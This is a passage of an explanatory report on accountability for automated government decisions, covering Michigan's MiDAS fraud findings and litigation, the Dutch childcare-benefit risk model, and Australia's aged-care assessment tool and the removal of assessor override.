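In late 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 93% of them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) compares this with the 53,633 cases the system had flagged in total. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency first reviewed cases the computer had decided alone, then turned to cases in which staff had played some part. The 22,427 findings were therefore not a random sample.

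*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the final figures from a review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The combined rate, about 70%, is the fairer figure for the whole program.

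In most reversals, the agency still thought it had overpaid the person, but no longer thought the person had intended to defraud it. The 93% is therefore an error rate for accusations of fraud, and is little help in estimating how often MiDAS was wrong about overpayments. But the fraud penalty made up four-fifths of a bill like Cahoo's.

The 44% also suggests that human involvement was a weak safeguard. Staff who decided cases often applied the same logic trees as the computer, and they too found fraud when a claimant didn't respond. By May 2017, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement.

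### Suing the officials

The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015 and produced a settlement that stopped collections and required the agency to review its findings. The settlement did not compensate anyone for a ruined credit record or a bankruptcy. In March 2017, Cahoo and others sued for damages in *Cahoo v. SAS*, naming nineteen agency staff members and three contractors.

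The claimants left the agency out of their federal suit because states are generally immune from damages claims there. Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, does allow claims against individuals who use state power to violate the Constitution. The claimants relied on due process, the rule that a government must tell people what it accuses them of and give them a hearing before it takes their property. Officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known about it.

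The officials lost at first. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused them immunity on the due process claim. The claimants alleged that the agency had cut off benefits and seized money without warning, which earlier cases plainly forbade. The court wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected the idea that the software was to blame.

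But at that stage the judges had to take the allegations as true, and the case shrank once both sides had gathered evidence. In December 2020 Lawson refused to let the claimants represent all 67,740 people whose cases had passed through MiDAS. Some of those people had received confusing letters while others had received none, and only some had suffered from averaging. He thought the court would have to examine the claims one at a time, because each depended on what the person had actually known. Three of the claimants had also gone bankrupt without listing the lawsuit among their assets, which gave the defendants another argument.

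Lawson also dismissed three managers who had collected debts or handled bankruptcies. One of them, Debra Singleton, had no power even to stop a collection, so holding her liable would have made her a moral crumple zone. Two senior officials remained:

- Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, after MiDAS had gone live. The fraud forms carried her name under the words "authorized by".
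- Stephen Geskey, a lawyer, ran the policy group. He testified that he had recommended against the fraud-finding logic trees, but he also drafted the agency's letter defending automatic decisions to the federal government.

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted both of them immunity by two votes to one. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the evidence had changed the case. MiDAS had found the four remaining claimants guilty only after their benefits had ended, and the agency had taken money or refused new benefits months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. No earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate in that situation.

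The majority wrote that it made no sense for MiDAS to judge intent or to use averaging. But it did not accept that the software was responsible, since it said it would have ruled the same way if staff had carried out every step. Moffett-Massey and Geskey won because the law had not given them clear enough warning.

Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. In her view, the injury occurred when the agency declared someone guilty, so the questionnaire was the only warning that counted, and a jury should decide whether it was good enough. Her view seems closer to what the claimants went through, because a right of appeal is not much use to someone who never saw the letter. The majority answered that nobody had produced evidence linking the two supervisors to the way the agency delivered its letters.

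Under Section 1983, courts judge officials one by one, much as Dennis Thompson recommended for the problem of many hands, and in this case that left nobody to pay damages. Qualified immunity made this outcome more likely, because there is seldom a precedent against a new procedure. Lawson had found the questionnaires constitutionally deficient, but the majority declined to decide the point, so its ruling gives future officials who approve similar forms no clearer warning than these two had.

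### "We built what they ordered"

FAST Enterprises wrote the software, and CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. Both companies argued that the agency had made all the decisions that mattered.

FAST had some good evidence for this. The agency supplied the logic trees, and the official who led the project testified that the agency alone controlled them. But witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the forms, and FAST had promised in its contract to develop form templates that met legal requirements on delivery.

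CSG's record was mixed. It recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant provided good information, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. But it also advised the agency to make the questionnaire clearer, which the agency did not do, and to have an examiner review each decision the computer recommended. Under that plan, however, an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree.

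Lawson rejected the companies' arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in March 2021. He held that a company can help to cause a violation even if the state makes the final decision, provided the company could foresee what the state would do. FAST also argued that it had acted in good faith. Lawson rejected "just following orders" as a defence and said that the good-faith defence protects companies that rely on a law a court later strikes down, whereas Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

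Lawson conceded that FAST's argument about causation was stronger than CSG's, because FAST may have had little control over policy. His ruling meant only that a jury could find the companies liable, and no jury heard the case. The claimants dropped it in January 2024, and *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported a settlement without giving its terms. One judge had therefore rejected the companies' defence that they built the system to order, but there was no final ruling on it. Lawson treated the companies as participants in the state's wrong, whereas European product liability law would start from whether their software was defective.

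### The state's own liability

In 2015, Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency itself in Michigan's courts. They too alleged a violation of due process, but under the state constitution. A government can usually plead immunity when sued for damages, and Michigan's highest court had never specifically held that people could claim money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights.

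The Michigan Supreme Court did so in July 2022, by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It allowed such claims unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or the law already provides an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that governmental immunity is no defence to them. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote in the majority opinion that a state that violates constitutional rights "is liable for the harm it causes", as quoted in Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022).

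Bauserman was suing the agency rather than individual officials, so he did not face qualified immunity, the defence that defeated Cahoo's claim against the two supervisors the following year. The ruling only allowed his claim to go ahead, but it led the state to agree in October 2022 to settle for $20 million.

That came on top of $20.8 million in refunds the agency had announced in 2017. The refunds average about $470 for each of the roughly 44,000 reversed findings. The average is low partly because the agency had never collected anything from many of the people it accused. The first 2,571 people to receive refunds were due about $2,100 each.

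Meanwhile, the fund that held the agency's penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Some of the fund came from people who really had cheated, so its size does not show how much the state wrongly took. It also excludes losses that were never paid to the state and that a refund could not undo, such as those that came with the bankruptcies of Cahoo, Cole and a third claimant, Kristen Mendyk.

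Public money paid for the refunds and the *Bauserman* settlement. Moffett-Massey had moved to "special projects" in January 2017. Michelle Beebe, who came from Utah to run the agency, said she wanted to fix its problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

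## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a risk score that chose whom to suspect

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score for mistakes. Staff checked the applications that scored highest. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, which applied fixed rules to work out what people owed, the program did not calculate debts. But a parent who failed the check could lose the whole benefit, sometimes for several years back.

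The ruinous debts came from rules that officials applied after the model had selected a file, and officials were already applying those rules before the model existed. The model itself also harmed people, and it has become a standard example of a harmful algorithm.

### How a file reached the top of the pile

The Dutch state pays much of a working family's childcare bill in advance, based on what the parents report. If the report is wrong, the benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, claims the money back. The model's official purpose was to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts.

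The office's own staff built the program in 2013, so there was no supplier to share the blame, as there was in Michigan. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, the staff trained it on thousands of applications that reviewers had already judged correct or incorrect. The program identified features that were more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between home and nursery, and gave each a weight. Every month it scored all the draft decisions from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% fell below 0.2.

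Staff then checked the highest scores. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the number at 100 a month. But the government later counted about 26,000 childcare checks from 2014 to 2019, or more than 350 a month, so 100 cannot have been a fixed limit. The ministry says the cut-off moved with the number of staff available. The same score could therefore get a family checked in one month and not in another.

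The office used the reviewers' conclusions as new training examples for the model. If reviewers marked an application as incorrect because a receipt was missing, the model became better at finding people with missing receipts. Over the years, the office also added some randomly chosen applications to the examples, which would have weakened this effect without removing it.

### Two ways of counting foreignness

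One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The office said it included the indicator because a gang had recently registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names, and because staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. Dual nationals counted as Dutch, and lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself to get someone checked. The office dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

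Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator had asked the tax authority about nationality in July 2017, and the tax authority had replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits office conceded that this answer had been incomplete.

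There was also a second indicator, which the ministry did not draw attention to until April 2022. It measured how long ago a person had received their citizen service number, and the office's own documents gave its purpose as finding out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. An official study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compares the childcare applicants whom staff checked with everyone receiving the benefit:

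| | Checked after selection | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

On these figures, a foreign recipient was about six times as likely to be checked as a Dutch one, and a single parent was about twenty times as likely as a parent with a partner. Even so, public debate has concentrated on nationality. Neither ratio isolates the effect of one indicator, because the same people were often foreign, single and poor. Part of the pattern also reflects the benefit itself, which pays most to families on low incomes and so exposes them to the largest debts.

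### What the checkers were told

The staff who checked a file didn't know its score or why the model had selected it. This limits automation bias, since people can't defer to a score they haven't seen. But the office's system registered these jobs under the heading "high risk", so the staff may well have known that a file was considered suspicious without knowing why.

If checkers had known that a long distance to the nursery had raised an application's score, they could have confirmed the address and closed the case. Because they weren't given the reason, they had to test the application against every legal condition and look for any fault. They also couldn't tell the parent why the application had been selected.

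Staff, not the model, decided whether a parent was entitled to the benefit, and they could clear a file. But while they reviewed it, the office held back the first payment on a new claim or the increase on an existing one, sometimes for months. If the parent did not send the requested documents, or the office failed to record them properly, staff wrongly cut the benefit.

### What €300 could cost

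Until October 2019, the office treated the benefit as all or nothing. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare bill themselves, and if a small part of that share was missing, staff could cancel the whole year's benefit. In a simplified example, a single mother has a nursery bill of €15,000 for the year, and the state covers €13,500 of it. If she pays only €1,200 of the remaining €1,500, staff could cancel the full €13,500.

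- Benefit received: 0.9 × €15,000 = €13,500
- Costs actually paid: €13,500 + €1,200 = €14,700
- Benefit due on those costs: 0.9 × €14,700 = €13,230
- Debt if the office corrects the error in proportion: €13,500 − €13,230 = €270
- Debt under all or nothing: €13,500

Under the strict reading, her debt is 50 times as large. Suppose she earns the average income of the parents the model selected, about €1,250 a month. If she repaid the debt over 24 months, she would owe €562.50 a month, or 45% of her income. If the office also stopped her current benefit, the nursery bill alone would exceed what was left of her income, so she would have to give up the nursery place and perhaps her job.

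She could ask for a personal repayment plan based on what she could afford. But the office refused such plans to people it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and the Ministerie van Financiën admitted in a second letter, in December 2021, that staff had often applied the label on weak evidence or because a debt exceeded a certain amount. So the €13,500 debt that the rules had created from her €270 mistake could itself count as evidence that she had cheated. The label could also lead to forced collection, and in some cases the tax authority refused to join a voluntary settlement with a person's other creditors.

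When parents appealed, the courts usually applied the same reading. For years the Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule because it held that the law allowed nothing milder. In October 2019 it changed its position and allowed benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. Parliament had not amended the law in the meantime, so the milder reading had presumably been available all along. The court's own review in 2021 concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

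### Separating the model from the rest

| What happened to a family | Part played by the model | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked its application | Large, though staff also checked high claims, fraud reports and customers of suspected childcare agencies | Analysts who chose the indicators; managers who set staffing |
| It lost a year's benefit over a small error | None | Parliament and ministers, who made the law; officials, who read it strictly |
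| The office refused it a payment plan | None | Fraud and debt-collection staff |
| It lost its appeal | None | Judges |

Chermaine Leysner, one of the best-known victims, fits this division badly. Melissa Heikkila of Politico reported that Leysner was a student with three small children when she received a bill for more than €100,000. The ordeal lasted nine years, during which she suffered depression and burnout and separated from the children's father. Heikkila's article is about the dangers of algorithms, but Leysner received the bill in 2012, the year before the model went into use.

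Amnesty International has described the model's role in two ways. Its press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) claimed that racial profiling was built into the system and that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents as a result. But *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of answers about the same research, calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The second description is more accurate. Amnesty was right that a foreign parent got a higher score than a Dutch parent with the same file, and that nobody had put proper safeguards in place. The office did not adopt its assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021, eight months after shutting the model down for good.

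The data protection authority could rule on the use of nationality, but not on whether a €13,500 debt was fair. Parliament's two inquiries examined the whole chain of decisions. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. It also described pressure to make extra fraud checks pay for themselves. In 2024 the second, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), looked further back into Dutch fraud policy, again faulted all three branches of the state, and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

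The model may still have played a larger part than the table suggests. Some of the worst treatment came from group investigations, in which a special team suspected a childcare agency of organising fraud and the office then pursued the parents who used it. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the model had played no role in these investigations. Four months later it corrected itself in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), acknowledging that staff had added risk scores to the assessments of a team that helped to start such investigations. It ordered outside research into how far the scores had spread.

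### Fines, prosecutors and a slow repair

In early January 2021, the public prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation. It saw no sign that officials had committed extortion or criminal discrimination, and the tax authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution. Prosecutors thought these were policy choices that politicians should account for. On 15 January, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned.

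The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 over the use of nationality, and in 2022 it fined the tax authority €3.7 million over its fraud register, so in both cases public money went from one part of the state to another.

Compensation has cost far more. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and it has since recognised more than 40,000. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports a finding by the newspaper NRC, based on seven insiders, that at least 20,000 of them did not qualify. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings about this. The ministry did not directly deny the figure but said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. It will not ask for the money back.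 After the damage done by demanding perfect paperwork, erring on the side of paying is understandable, but it made parents with serious losses wait longer for help.

Those parents can claim further damages through a government website, which can produce an offer within a month, or through a foundation, SGH, which listens to a parent's story and works out the damage from it. The SGH route takes three times as long, and some parents have to queue first, but four in five choose it. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH settles about 300 claims a month and needs to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of an offer to every eligible parent by the end of 2027. That implies roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until the middle of 2029 at the present pace. A year's delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's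 *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

Some harms are only now getting attention. The authorities took some victims' children into care, and a promised review of all those cases is not going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

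### Did the resignation answer for anything?

Rutte argued that the whole system had failed and that only the cabinet as a whole could take responsibility. Dennis Thompson rejected this kind of collective answer, but it has more merit here than usual. The law dated from 2005, the drive against fraud from about 2011 and the model from 2013, so the causes spanned several governments and no single minister had combined them. By resigning, the cabinet also publicly admitted that the state was in the wrong, which parents had waited years to hear.

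The cabinet's resignation, though, did little to make anyone answer for the scandal. Parliament's inquiry had given the best explanation a month earlier, when the €30,000 was also promised. The resignation added only a light penalty. Elections were due in March anyway, nearly all the ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Rutte led the next cabinet after his party won. The resignation also did not penalise the judges, the managers or the analysts who had chosen the indicators.

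It also didn't help a parent who wanted to know why the office had picked her. The ministry maintains that it cannot isolate the effect of any one indicator, because the indicators interacted and their weights kept changing. That is a fair point about the model over six years, but a poor excuse for not explaining a single parent's score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the points for each indicator, so for some months at least the office could have shown a parent how her score was calculated. The office can no longer retrieve the indicator scores for 2014 from its archive.

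Sandra Palmen is the minister now in charge of the repair. In 2017, as a lawyer at the benefits office, she wrote a memo advising that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside. In October 2026, members of parliament told her repeatedly that her answers about the delays were too vague. She had caused none of the original harm, but she had to explain the repair to parliament and could still change it, so she offered more accountability than the cabinet did by resigning.

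## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: a human who signs but cannot change the result

An assessor interviews an older Australian who needs home care and enters the answers into a program, which turns them into a funding level. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then issues the decision. Since 1 November 2025, the delegate has not been allowed to choose another level, even when the program's result looks plainly too low. The Dutch officials had more freedom, because they could clear a suspicious file after checking it.

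Critics soon compared the program, called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), to Robodebt. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the minister for aged care whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". The legal positions are almost opposite, though, because Robodebt's officials used averages that the law did not allow, while the law requires the IAT's delegates to accept the program's result.

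### From an interview to a funding level

The government pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion. The national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. It describes the assessment tool (IAT) as a rules-based algorithm.

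Assessors ask about a person's physical, social and personal circumstances. Where it seems useful, they add one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, which cover such things as memory, mobility and depression. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released in July under freedom of information law explain that the program then considers three things:

1. What the person is able to do.
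2. How well the person's needs are already being met.
3. "Compounding factors" that make this person's situation more complex than that of others with the same abilities and the same help.

The result may be one of eight funding levels in Support at Home, the main home-care program. It may instead be a place in a separate home support program, or no ongoing help at home. Another algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home, which affects how long they wait.

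The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the criteria for each level, but not all of the arithmetic. An official noted in an email that October that the rules cover the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third. These equations are weighted sums whose weights analysts have fitted to past records. Without the weights, neither an older person nor her doctor could use the rules to work out her level.

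### Override ends on the eve of launch

During the 2024–25 budget process, the government decided to end override, according to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Many assessors seem to have learned of it much later. Officials were settling "dot points on override" among themselves on 14 October 2025, and were still exchanging notes on example cases on 19 and 20 October. The department scheduled the new edition of the assessors' manual for 31 October, the day before the system started.

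The new manual allowed assessors to depart from the program's result only to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. It forbade them from moving anyone between levels of ongoing home support, and gave a change from level 3 to level 4 as an example.

The department told assessment organisations that it had "clarified" the circumstances for overriding the result, but the questions it drafted for its own staff were blunter. One began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the form, and that the department would monitor the results. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The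 answer was no, though assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests.

The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases. Anyone who pressed it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise unauthorised overrides with the organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

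| Person | Task | Power over the level at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Interviews the older person and enters the answers | None, except through the answers |
| Assessment delegate | Issues the decision | Could request the correction of an error within 42 days |
| Older person or registered supporter | Receives the notice | Could ask the department to reconsider within 28 days |
| Department | Maintains the algorithm | Could revise the formula for everybody |

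Officials justified the change by pointing to section 81-10 of the rules, which they read as allowing only the program's level. They called this "clear legal guidance", but the department withheld several pages of the correspondence as legally privileged, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The reading is probably correct, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors lacked the authority to substitute a decision. It explains why a delegate could not help an individual, but not why the government wanted rules that prevented it.

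### What the 22,002 assessments tested

The department repeatedly cites the figure of 22,000 in defending the tool. It comes from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments with an early version of the form, mainly to collect data for refining the classification system. The trial could show whether assessors could use the questions and what sort of answers they would get. Because the department had not yet finished the algorithm, the trial could not show whether the final version gave people the right amount of care.

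The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the data. The firm did not review the modelling. It mainly assessed whether the data was suitable for building a system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining them. It advised that any system intended for funding should first run for a while without affecting anyone's money. It wrote that whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope". It also treated the possibility that a human would still make the final decision as an important limit on its opinion.

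The trial collected little data on some conditions. Fewer than 3% of participants took each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression, or at most about 660 people per test. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for taking them. Low use of the memory tests in the first half of the trial was more worrying, because the department had to remind assessors how important the tests were, and an algorithm can't take account of dementia that nobody has tested for or recorded.

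In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department also cited more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman responded that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Officials had told senators in June 2026 that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

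Two hundred thousand assessments do not by themselves show whether the program assigns the right levels. Checking that requires comparing the program's level for a person with an independent judgement of what that person needs. David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that no independent clinicians had verified the results. An April 2026 article in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, said no study had measured how well such combined assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

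### The case for a fixed result

The government has a serious argument for not letting assessors change the result. Money for aged care is limited, so a higher funding level for one person leaves less for others unless the budget grows. The department also wants people with similar needs to receive similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Assessors work for many organisations, and some are bound to be more generous than others. If they could raise levels freely, people with persistent families might do better than people who lived alone and didn't complain.

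On this view, assessors should use their expertise to answer the tool's questions. A nurse who notices that a man cannot safely get out of his chair records it, and the formula then applies to him as it does to every other man with the same difficulty. The nurse judges his condition, and the government decides how much money goes with it. This is a reasonable division of labour and a common one in public benefits, since few people would want a caseworker to set a pension by her own sense of what the pensioner deserves.

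The argument is strong against unlimited overrides but much weaker against recorded ones. The software already prompted users for a reason, and the department planned to monitor how often each organisation overrode results. If one organisation did so ten times as often as its neighbours, the department could have asked why. It could also have used the overrides to find out where the formula was going wrong, which is harder once nobody can override the results.

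### Correct answers and a wrong level

Consistency guarantees only that the same answers produce the same level. Suppose two women have the same trouble with washing, dressing and cooking, and each has a husband who does these things for her. One husband is 70 and fit, while the other is 88 and close to collapse. If the form has no place for this difference, or the formula gives it too little weight, both women get the same level even though every answer on both forms is true.

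A formula fitted to averages is also likely to err in one direction for the people who need most. Imagine that a regression equation accounts for half the variation in what people need. Among people whose real need is A$20,000 a year above the average, the equation would then predict, on average, a need only A$10,000 above it:

average predicted difference = 0.5 × A$20,000 = A$10,000

People with unusually low needs would get predictions that were too high, so the budget could still balance. The true figure for the IAT may be much better than one half, and regression produces only one of its three layers. But any imperfect regression equation pulls extreme cases towards the middle, so a tool can be affordable and accurate on average and still give the frailest people too little.

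The Greens, one of the parties trying to restore assessors' power to override the tool, argue in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm consistently underrates people's needs, including those of some people with motor neurone disease, which gets worse quickly. Ageing Australia, the providers' association, had gathered more than 150 examples of incorrect results by July, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The examples show that the tool makes errors, but not how often. Providers have an interest in finding people who were given too little, because they earn more when clients have larger budgets, and people who get too much rarely complain. In its submission *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, a watchdog with no such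 interest, also listed flaws in the tool among the reasons older people were declining faster.

If the errors in the 11 tests are independent, they partly cancel when the tool combines them, because some are too high and others too low. Adding 11 equally noisy scores then multiplies the typical error by about 3.3 (the square root of 11) rather than by 11. This makes another common criticism less convincing, made in the April article in Aged Care Insite, that each test has its own error rate and that the errors compound. Assessors don't usually need all the tests anyway. The danger is greater when one cause distorts many answers at once, for example when someone tells the assessor, out of pride, that they can manage everything. This is harder to notice by phone, and Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told a Senate committee that assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone.

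Mistakes about priority can do as much harm as mistakes about funding. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), an opinion piece on a trade site, describes people in their nineties who were told under the system that they could wait a year. A 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait. This doesn't show whether earlier care would have kept him alive, but he spent his last months without help that the government had agreed he needed.

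### Blaming the assessor

When the national press took up these cases, the department blamed the people who had filled in the forms, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The article accused officials of forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them at fault for those mistakes. Ryan said the department had "missed the point".

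The department's view had some basis, because assessors do make mistakes. In the trial, they neglected the memory tests until someone reminded them. An assessor who records that a woman can shower alone, without asking her, is to blame for the low level that follows. To tell this kind of mistake from a fault in the formula, the department can enter the correct answers and run the program again. The assessor's entry caused the problem if the level rises to what the woman needs, but if the level stays the same, the people who designed and approved the formula have to explain it.

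At launch, the correction procedure covered only the first kind of mistake. An assessor who blames herself for the second kind, or takes the family's anger over it, is in a moral crumple zone, because she had no power over the result but is the only person in the system the family has met.

Officials told a Senate committee that delegates could not override the result, which led Pocock to ask what the delegate was for, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports. A delegate can still notice an obvious mistake and ask for a correction, and the older person can challenge the delegate's decision because the law allows reviews of classification decisions. But someone answerable for a decision should be able to explain it and correct it. For most of the tool's first year, delegates had no published version of the third layer to explain, and they could correct a wrong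 level only if somebody had made a mistake on the form.

This is an extreme case of nominal review. More staff and longer appointments would not have helped, because the delegate lacked the legal power.

### Reviews and withdrawn requests

An older person or a registered supporter had 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider, which is a demanding deadline for someone frail enough to need home care. If the family first complained to the assessor, and the assessor agreed that an answer was wrong, the delegate had 42 days from the original decision to request a correction. In June 2026 the government changed how staff could correct errors, but it did not restore the power to override the result.

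In mid-2026, while senators were considering a bill to restore override, Aged Care Guide published these results:

| Outcome of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewers kept the decision | 92 |
| Reviewers varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| The applicant withdrew | 215 |
| The request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed the result in 132 (59%) of the 224 requests that reached a decision. This is not the tool's error rate, because people are more likely to ask for a review when something has clearly gone wrong, and most older people probably never ask. It is still a high rate of reversal for a system promoted mainly as correct and consistent.

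Withdrawals are harder to interpret. Some applicants may have withdrawn because staff had fixed the problem or arranged a new assessment, while others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. Withdrawn requests and those that lacked standing made up 317 of the 541 cases, so nearly three in five ended without anyone deciding whether the level was right.

If the department's reading of section 81-10 is correct, it also limits what a review can achieve. A reviewer who must apply the same criteria can correct a false answer and run the program again. The answers for the woman with the exhausted husband were all true, so the reviewer would get the same level.

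### The Senate votes to restore override

Political opposition grew through the first half of 2026. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged-care advisory panel, also compared the tool to Robodebt. In June Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill to give assessors their power back. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Senate passed it on 2 July.

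Under the bill, a qualified assessor could overturn the result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. The bill would therefore correct mistakes mainly in one direction. This helps applicants, but it means the government's worry about cost has some merit, because nobody would lower the levels of people who had received too much. A bill that let assessors change a level in either direction would have been fairer in principle, though few assessors would enjoy telling applicants that the tool had overestimated their needs.

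On the morning of the vote, the government announced a smaller change that would allow overrides in "outlier" cases. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, and it had not become law by late October.

### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had announced an investigation in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and a form of review that older people could use. The Ombudsman was much more critical this time than in 2017, when it published its report on Robodebt without its own lawyers' conclusion that the law did not authorise averaging.

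The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the answers led to the result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on openness and independent monitoring of automated decisions.

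The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in the email about the regression equations that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both were right, because the formula was simple enough for outsiders to inspect but the department had not given it to them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after launch and 20 days before the report appeared. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

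The government took the final say away from assessors without evidence that the tool was better, and it was the department's responsibility to produce that evidence. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one, and nobody has shown the tool to be worse than the assessors it overrules. Experienced clinicians disagree with one another, and some of their decisions would also have been wrong if they had kept the final say.

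The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and referred to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The review route planned for January 2027

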